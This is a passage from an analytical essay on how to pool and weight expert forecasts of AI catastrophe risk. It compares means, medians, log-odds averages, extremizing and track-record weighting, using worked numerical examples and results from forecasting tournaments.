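0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 7.0%.

But 0.01% is −9.210 in log odds, and the log-odds average falls by almost half:

0.9 × (−2.920) + 0.1 × (−9.210) = −3.549, or 2.8%.

The median is again 5%, and the trimmed mean is 6.3%. An organizer who worries only about alarmists might therefore choose the log-odds average over the mean, which would give the dismissers more influence than the alarmists had.

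Dismissers who write 0% cause a worse problem, because a single 0% makes the log-odds average 0% whatever the other 99 people say. Analysts usually replace it with a small number, but Powell, Satopää and colleagues (2024) say in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that they know of no principled way to choose that number. If all ten dismissers write 0%, the pooled figure is 4.4% when the analyst replaces each 0% with 1%, 2.8% with 0.01%, and 1.8% with one in a million.

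### Whether the rule changes what people say

In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) call a rule manipulable if someone can move the result toward her own view by misreporting that view. The mean is manipulable, but the median isn't, because people who are already above the median can't raise it by exaggerating.

This protection covers people who want the published figure to match their belief, but not an advocate who believes 3% and wants a high figure. Someone who writes 90% because it feels satisfying has no reason to stop under any pooling rule, although the median will give her answer no more weight than a 6%.

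Experiments on other subjects suggest that people partly respond to these incentives. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, had groups of five divide a budget among three projects. Under the mean, people voted for extremes when they could easily see that this would help them. Under a median adjusted so that the shares added up to the budget, more people voted truthfully, but many still didn't, even when honesty would have served them just as well. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, found that people kept exaggerating under trimmed means unless the trimming was very heavy.

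Evidence from real judges is more encouraging. In *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026) studied 29,383 scores from freestyle skiing, which began dropping each run's highest and lowest score in the 2018/19 season. Before the change, judges scored skiers from their own country higher than the other judges did, by 0.43 points out of 100 in men's events and 0.58 in women's. After it, they scored these skiers 0.10 points lower than the other judges did in men's events and 0.21 points higher in women's.

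This is surprising, because a biased judge should still give the top score. The organizers will delete that score, but the second-highest then stays in the average instead of being deleted. Judges may be protecting their reputations, since the results sheet shows everyone whose score was struck out. Forecasters in an anonymous AI survey wouldn't face that embarrassment, so the laboratory results are probably the better guide to how trimming would affect their answers.

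### Where the median fails

The median stays at 5% with up to 15 advocates if they replace equal numbers of people from each group. With 25 advocates, only 45 of the 100 people still say 5% or less. The 50th and 51st people then say 10%, so the median doubles to 10%. With 25 dismissers instead, the median would fall from 5% to 3%.

The median can also fail without outliers. Suppose everyone who believes 5% or more doubles the odds they state, perhaps because each thinks a little emphasis is harmless. Those who believe 5% double their odds from 1/19 to 2/19, which is a probability of 9.5%. Those who believe 10% state 18.2%, and those who believe 20% state 33.3%. The median forecaster is still someone who believes 5%, so the median rises from 5% to 9.5%.

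| Panel | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sincere | 7.8% | 7.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Ten advocates at 90% | 16.0% | 8.7% | 5% | 8.3% |
| Ten dismissers at 0.01% | 7.0% | 6.3% | 5% | 2.8% |
| 25 advocates at 90% | 28.4% | 24.1% | 10% | 16.2% |
| Everyone at 5% or above doubles their odds | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 7.6% |

In the last row, the median nearly doubles, while the mean rises by two-thirds and the log-odds average by about half. Both averages still include the 40 people at 1% and 3% who didn't shade their forecasts, but the median depends only on the people in the middle, who did. A camp that plays down the risk can also shift the median. If everyone at 5% or below halves their odds, the median drops to 2.6%.

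Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *From Means to Medians*, reached a matching result for financial benchmarks, the published prices that traders sometimes rig. If rigging a price costs the same no matter how far it moves, a manipulator moves a few prices a long way, and the median is the best defense. If the cost rises ever more steeply with the size of the distortion, the manipulator moves all the prices slightly, and the mean is best. When both kinds of cost apply, a trimmed mean is best.

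His manipulator controls many prices at once, whereas forecasters act separately, but his cost assumptions apply fairly well to forecasters too. People who mind big lies more than small ones will shade their forecasts a little, as in the simple shading model with its squared penalty. People who don't mind lying at all will write 90%. An organizer who doesn't know which kind of forecaster she has can't be sure that the median is the safe choice.

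*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) proves that if at most k experts are lying, the best rule is to trim the k lowest and k highest reports and average the rest. The proof needs strong assumptions: each expert reports only "high" or "low", the honest experts are all equally well informed, the liars are a limited share of the panel, and the aim is to minimize absolute error. With squared error, as in the Brier score, the best formula is different. When Guo and Kong allowed a wider range of reports and evidence, a small group of liars could seriously damage the combined forecast.

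A wide spread of honest answers makes every such rule less reliable. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) tested medians and trimmed means in a setting where several auditors pool their data to check an algorithm for discrimination and some of them cheat. In one comparison, the cheating auditors fooled the trimmed mean in 47% of runs, even with the best possible amount of trimming each time. The honest auditors' figures were too scattered for the false ones to stand out. Sincere estimates of AI risk are at least as scattered, so a forecast of 90% isn't suspicious in itself.

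If an organizer knew that her panel's forecasts were biased upward, she could publish a percentile below the 50th. In this example, the 40th percentile is 3%, and it stays at 3% when everyone who forecast 5% or more doubles their odds. But if the panel were sincere, the 40th percentile would understate its view of the risk. To choose the percentile, she would have to know the direction and size of the bias, which the camps dispute.

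### Medians of linked questions

Medians can also contradict each other. Three experts forecast the chance of AGI by 2040 and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives, and multiply the two:

| | AGI by 2040 | Catastrophe if AGI arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Cleo | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Median | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The first two medians multiply to 20% (half of 40%), but the third is 10%, so a campaigner can quote either figure. If the organizer makes her numbers agree by multiplying the first two medians, she publishes 20%. Ana, who believes the risk is 9%, can then move the published figure closer to her own by pretending that AGI is unlikely. If she writes 20% in the first column, its median falls to 20% and the published risk falls to 8%.

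Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked, no rule can accept every set of consistent answers, treat all people and all answers equally, always give consistent results, and give nobody an opportunity like Ana's. It is best to ask for the overall risk directly, publish the median of those answers, and warn readers that the medians for the separate steps won't multiply to the overall median.

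### Extremizing

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious. Analysts sometimes correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled figure further toward 0 or 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) gives two reasons for doing this. First, each forecaster has only part of the evidence and is cautious because of what she doesn't know, so the group as a whole has grounds to be more confident than its average member. Second, random errors pull the mean toward 50%, since someone whose answer should be 1% has far more room to err upward than downward. This second problem doesn't affect the median.

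The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power, which multiplies the log odds by the same number. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tried a power of 1.55 on 899 resolved Metaculus questions. With a power of 1.5, the sincere panel gives

1.5 × (−2.920) = −4.380, or 1.2%,

and the panel with ten advocates gives

1.5 × (−2.408) = −3.612, or 2.6%.

Extremizing multiplies every shift in the log odds by 1.5, whether or not the shift comes from honest forecasts. This increases the factor by which the ten advocates raise the pooled odds from 1.7 to 2.2. Their effect falls from 3.1 to 1.4 percentage points, but they now make the risk appear more than twice as high. With the ten dismissers, the extremized figure is 0.5%.

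The organizer's choice of formula matters even more than the advocates do, since extremizing alone cut the sincere panel's figure by three-quarters. It may also have pushed in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that a forecast is extreme when it is far from the usual frequency of the event, not from 50%. It rains on about 10% of days in Phoenix, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. If the starting point for AI catastrophe were 1%, the panel's evidence would have moved it up to 5.1%, and extremizing should move it up further:

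−4.595 + 1.5 × (−2.920 + 4.595) = −2.083, or 11.1%.

The same hundred sincere answers can therefore produce 1.2% or 11.1%, depending on a base rate that nobody can observe. Organizers can't fit the power to past results either, because there are no past extinctions. The theory offers little help with dishonest panels, since *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still lists strategic and biased experts among its open questions. Organizers shouldn't extremize forecasts of AI catastrophe, at least in any figure they expect journalists to quote.

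### When the minority is right

The ten people at 90% might be sincere, and they might even have seen an unreleased system that the other 90 know nothing about. The median would still be 5%, because it gives ten well-informed forecasters no more influence than ten exaggerators.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, which is a strong argument for pooling. But on four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of only 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from the experts. For AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters gave 2.3% and experts 8.6%. The forecasters who expected faster progress were closer to the truth, but a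 median would have given them little influence in a panel made up mostly of superforecasters.

*Metaculus and medians* quotes a forecaster with the same complaint about the low end. He was confident that the cryptocurrency Tether wouldn't collapse in 2021 and thought the community's probability was much too high, but his vote counted no more than a guesser's. A prediction market would have let him back his view with more money, but it would have let an advocate do the same.

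Powell and colleagues try to recover what such minorities know by looking for a long upper tail, which appears when a small group forecasts far above the rest. Their formula can shift the pooled forecast toward that tail or away from it, depending on whether similar minorities were right on past questions. This worked well on geopolitical and general knowledge questions. For AI catastrophe, there are no past outcomes to use, and a group of advocates would produce the same tail as a group of insiders.

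The mean at least keeps the minority in view. A reader who sees a 10% chance that the ten are right, and otherwise trusts the median, should put the risk at

0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 5 = 13.5%,

which is much closer to the mean of 16.0% than to the median. If the ten are advocates, the right figure is about 5%. No formula can choose between these, because it depends on who the ten people are and what they know.

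### What to publish beside the headline

Most major sources of AI forecasts use medians. AI Impacts reports a median for extinction risk but averages fitted curves for its timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute gives separate medians for experts, superforecasters and the public. It uses averages for some questions, such as how AI will rank among history's most important technologies by 2040. Experts gave an average of 35% to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. Averages suit such questions because the medians for several options may not add up to 100%.

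Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight and excludes bots by default. It describes the result as "fairly insensitive to outliers", but a group of advocates who forecast late can move it more easily than they could an unweighted median. If the ten advocates in the invented panel were the last to answer and each counted double, they would have 20 of the 110 votes, and the median would already be 10%. Until November 2024, Metaculus also calculated an extremized figure that gave more weight to people with better track records.

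The median is a reasonable headline for AI risk, provided the organizer commits to it before seeing the answers. Otherwise, even with the sincere panel, she could announce anything from 1.2% to 11.1% by changing how she pools the answers. She should also print the mean and the log-odds average, and say how she handled answers of 0%. The two averages help distinguish panels that have the same median. If the median is 5%, a mean of 16.0% shows that a few answers were very high, and a log-odds average of 2.8% shows that a few were very low. Neither average shows that those answers were insincere. If everyone in a camp misreports slightly, the differences between the three figures won't look unusual.

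Readers also need the distribution of forecasts, ideally as a file of anonymous answers, or at least as the share of people above 1%, 10% and 50%. In the invented panel, adding the advocates raises the share above 50% from zero to a tenth. With the full set of answers, anyone who distrusts the organizer's pooling rule can apply another.

Reporting results by group matters because a pooled median can depend on whom the organizer invited. If every AI safety researcher on a panel says 10% and every economist says 1%, the median is 10% with 60 researchers and 40 economists, and 1% with the numbers reversed. Publishing both figures, with the size of each group, keeps the mix of invitees from determining the reported result and shows readers that the disagreement is between the two groups.

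## Weighting forecasters by track record

A median or an unweighted mean gives a careless guesser the same weight as someone who has been right for years. Weighting by track record gives the more accurate forecaster more influence. It may also protect the published figure from people who exaggerate, since they should score badly, but only if they exaggerate on questions that somebody later checks.

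### Turning scores into weights

The organizer starts with questions that have already resolved and calculates each forecaster's average Brier score. The scores have to be adjusted for question difficulty, because someone who answers only easy questions will look skilled. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares each forecast with the median of the 11 that came before it on the same question.

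She then converts the scores into weights (w) and applies them to the answers (q) on the open question:

pool = (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …).

Suppose three people with average Brier scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 put the chance of some event at 2%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the pooled forecast is 9%. *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions* (2017) describes two other common schemes. One is linear weighting, in which each person's weight is proportional to a measure of past performance. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the organizer could use 0.25 minus each person's score as the measure. That gives weights of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and a pooled forecast of 6%.

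Exponential weights can favor the best forecasters much more strongly. One version is

w = e^(−α × Brier score),

where α is a number the organizer picks. At α = 20 the pool is 4.4%, and as α grows it approaches the best forecaster's 2%. An organizer who picks α after seeing the answers can therefore publish anything between 2% and 9%.

### How much it helps on ordinary questions

Karvetski and colleagues analyzed a tournament on world politics that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Among 990 forecasters, accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with accuracy in the next. Both measures also depended on how many questions people answered, so some of this consistency may come from continued participation. Past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, because luck matters so much on one question.

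The researchers also took the first thirty forecasts on each question and pooled only the ten or twenty from people with the best records. This was among the most effective selection methods they tried, and it improved on the mean more easily than on the median.

Other studies also support giving more weight to forecasters with good records. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a pooled Brier score of 0.146 for superforecasters, a quarter lower than the 0.195 for regular forecasters. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, prediction markets beat the simple mean of a forecasting poll, but polls of teams beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. Because these adjustments were combined, the result doesn't show the value of the track-record weights alone. However, *Forecasting* (2020),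 a review of the field, reports that a simple average often does better than weighted combinations, and that following a single expert may help only when expertise varies widely within the group.

The organizer also has to choose her best forecasters on different questions from those she uses to judge the pool. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between AI forecasting bots and professionals. A team of the top ten bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. If someone picks the top ten using the same questions that are used to score the team, part of such a gain is luck.

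Most of this evidence comes from questions about politics and current events, so it carries over to AI by analogy.

### An advocate with an excellent record

In the last section's invented panel, 90 sincere people had a mean forecast of 7.8% and ten advocates wrote 90%. The effect of weighting by track record depends on how accurate those ten are on other questions. The table also shows the result if the ten are instead dismissers who write 0.01%.

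| Weight of each of the ten | Mean, ten advocates at 90% | Mean, ten dismissers at 0.01% | Log-odds average, ten dismissers at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 12.1% | 7.4% | 3.7% |
| Normal | 16.0% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
| Double | 22.7% | 6.4% | 1.7% |

If the advocates exaggerate on every question, their poor track record halves their weight, and the pooled forecast falls to 12.1%. If they exaggerate only about catastrophe and answer honestly wherever someone will check, they could earn double weight, which would raise the pooled forecast to 22.7% and leave it more distorted than it would be without weighting.

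An advocate loses nothing by protecting their track record, because a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on every question that resolves. Even if the organizer could eventually score the catastrophe question, an advocate who had also been scored on 38 others could exaggerate that one forecast by ten percentage points and worsen their expected average Brier score by only 0.0003.

A forecaster can build a good track record without much skill. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench, a forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute that often shows forecasters a market price. Of 527 forecasters, most with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they were shown and none reliably beat it. Someone who copied the price would have outscored most of the field.

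Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, offer a partial defense. They measure how much the crowd's score improves or worsens when it includes a given person, and give weight only to people who improve it. Someone who copies the crowd adds nothing and gets little or no weight. The published version, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, reports that the method beat unweighted pools in a study of 1,233 people and almost 200 events. Chen, in *Contribution weighted model*, says the method can withstand dishonest forecasters. But no method based on past scores can detect someone who is dishonest only on unscored questions.

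An advocate can also get useful forecasts from an AI instead of copying other people. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. The advocate could use one for every question the organizer will check and write her own number for the rest.

Forecasts about AI itself show some evidence of this pattern. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The researchers suggest that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when there is less risk of embarrassment, which would be congenial inference. But a deliberate advocate would produce the same record, and so would an honest person who thinks the danger will come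 late. Someone who dismisses AI risk and understates it only in distant forecasts would be harder to notice, because a very low chance of extinction doesn't look extreme.

### The 2025 accuracy report

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made it possible to test whether the more accurate forecasters saw more or less danger. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering AI, climate technology, and biological and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

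Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

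Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks, from AI or anything else. If that is right, weighting by accuracy won't systematically raise or lower a risk estimate, but it will make the estimate noisier. Keeping only the ten most accurate people out of 100 makes the random error in the mean about three times as large.

A measured correlation near zero doesn't rule out a modest true one. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 questions to tell good forecasters apart reliably, so luck could considerably affect scores on only 38. If luck accounted for half the variation in people's scores and the true correlation between skill and risk estimates were 0.2, the measured correlation would average about 0.14, which is too small to be statistically significant in a group of 169.

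The two groups did differ on AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
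| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. The experts were further off on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert had forecast 0.60 million and the median superforecaster 0.32 million.

### Choosing the test questions

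An organizer who wants to weight the two groups can therefore choose which one gains. Take their medians for extinction caused by AI, 3% and 0.38%. Each row below uses the same forecasts and a rule that someone could defend in public:

| How the organizer sets the weights | Experts' weight against superforecasters' | Pooled risk |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy on all 38 questions | About 1 to 1 | 1.7% |
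| By average probability given to the four AI results | 2.5 to 1 | 2.3% |
| By multiplying the probabilities given to the four AI results | 65 to 1 | 3.0% |
| By closeness to the actual figure for carbon removal | 1 to 1.9 | 1.3% |

The third row follows the logic of Christiano's proposal to reweight himself and Yudkowsky by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to an Olympiad gold. Applied to four results, this method gives the experts nearly all the weight. It also treats the results as four separate pieces of evidence, although most of them probably happened because language models improved faster than expected.

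Testing forecasters only on AI questions keeps the test closest to the subject. Using all the questions provides a larger sample and avoids relying on a short run of AI results, which mostly shows who happened to expect fast progress. Both approaches are reasonable, so an organizer can pick the one that favors her side and sincerely believe she is being rigorous. Both also favor some general outlooks over others. People who expect little to happen score well on questions where little happened, and they will tend to give low probabilities of catastrophe whether or not they know anything about AI.

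Even "AI questions" is too broad a category for comparing track records. Open Philanthropy examined an earlier set of Metaculus forecasts on AI and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Optimists about progress would therefore score better than skeptics on a test built from benchmarks, but worse on one built from paper counts.

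Money can be at stake too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the test left out the discussion and updating superforecasters normally rely on, and that the company would have started with questions from real decision-makers. Those are fair points, but Good Judgment also gains if people accept them, because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

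### What Todd's scores say about company leaders

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of 18 months of AI forecasts ranks the groups differently from the tournament as a whole. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd says you would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

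Some of the misses were large. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, though full validation could take years. He was more bullish than most, but had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, as most correctly expected little effect on growth or employment so far.

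Company leaders profit from excitement about AI, but they made some of the best forecasts of the period. Superforecasters, who have no obvious reason to play AI down, were further from the truth. A forecaster's motive is therefore a poor guide to the size of their error, and an organizer who suspects company leaders of hype would do better to adjust the dates they forecast than to exclude their forecasts.

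I wouldn't give company leaders much extra weight on this evidence, though. Progress was unusually fast over those eighteen months, so people who always expect fast progress did well, but they would have done badly if it had stalled. Company leaders also know about unreleased models and can affect what they are forecasting, which helps more in predicting next year's products than in predicting what happens to humanity. Todd isn't neutral either, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favorable picture of forecasters generally. In that survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40% and the result was 40.7%, although the median for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low.

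The scoring method also matters. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades well-known predictions as hits or misses. It counted four of its first five settled predictions as misses, including Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen for their prominence can't establish anyone's record. But they show how a pass-or-fail rule can record Todd's "slightly too optimistic" as a failure, since it treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that is off by thirty years.

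### Accuracy on timelines and accuracy on catastrophe

Todd scores forecasts of how fast AI improves, but a forecast of catastrophe also requires a judgment about what AI will do once it is powerful. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events are moving about 70 to 90% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, which Todd considers one of the better records. The scenario's success in predicting revenue and benchmarks does not test the ending in which AI kills almost everyone.

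Suppose Ines gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and a 30% chance that it would cause a catastrophe, so her overall risk estimate is 24%. Omar gives 30% and 1%, so his is 0.3%. If Omar concludes from several years of results that Ines was right about timelines, he should raise his 30% to 80%, which brings his overall estimate to 0.8%. Ines's estimate is still thirty times as high because they disagree about whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, and her record provides no evidence on that question.

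An organizer who averages their overall figures gets about 12%. If she triples Ines's weight because of her record on timelines, the average rises to 18%, but much of the increase comes from a 30% estimate that nobody has tested. It makes more sense to weight forecasts of AGI's date by track record and leave forecasts of catastrophe unweighted. She can also tell readers which timelines go with which estimates of risk.

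The tournament showed no link in either direction between foreseeing AI's progress and understanding its dangers. Some people would still argue that good judgment carries over from one to the other, which may be partly true. The tournament's next large batch of questions doesn't resolve until 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would count heavily in the experts' favor, though it would depend on one man's opinion about how to define AGI.

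### Rules to set before the forecasts arrive

Some organizers will still want to use weights, especially for timelines. They should publish the test questions, the scoring rule and the formula for the weights before they see anyone's answer to the open question. To keep the test from favoring a side, each camp could nominate half of a large pool of questions, and the organizers could draw the test from it at random. About 100 questions would be ideal. The organizers also have to decide how to treat skipped questions, or forecasters will skip the ones they find hard.

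She should also limit the weights. If every forecaster's weight stays between half and one and a half times the normal weight, the ten advocates can't push the mean above 19.5%, compared with 22.7% when they count double. The limit may also give an honest forecaster with an exceptional record less influence than they deserve, but that seems acceptable for a question that nobody can check.

The organizer should publish the weighted and unweighted pools side by side. If the weighted pool is 22.7% and the unweighted pool is 16.0%, readers can see that the people with the best records gave higher forecasts. Readers should also look at those people's forecasts one by one, because the two numbers would be the same whether they came from ten careful experts or ten careful advocates.
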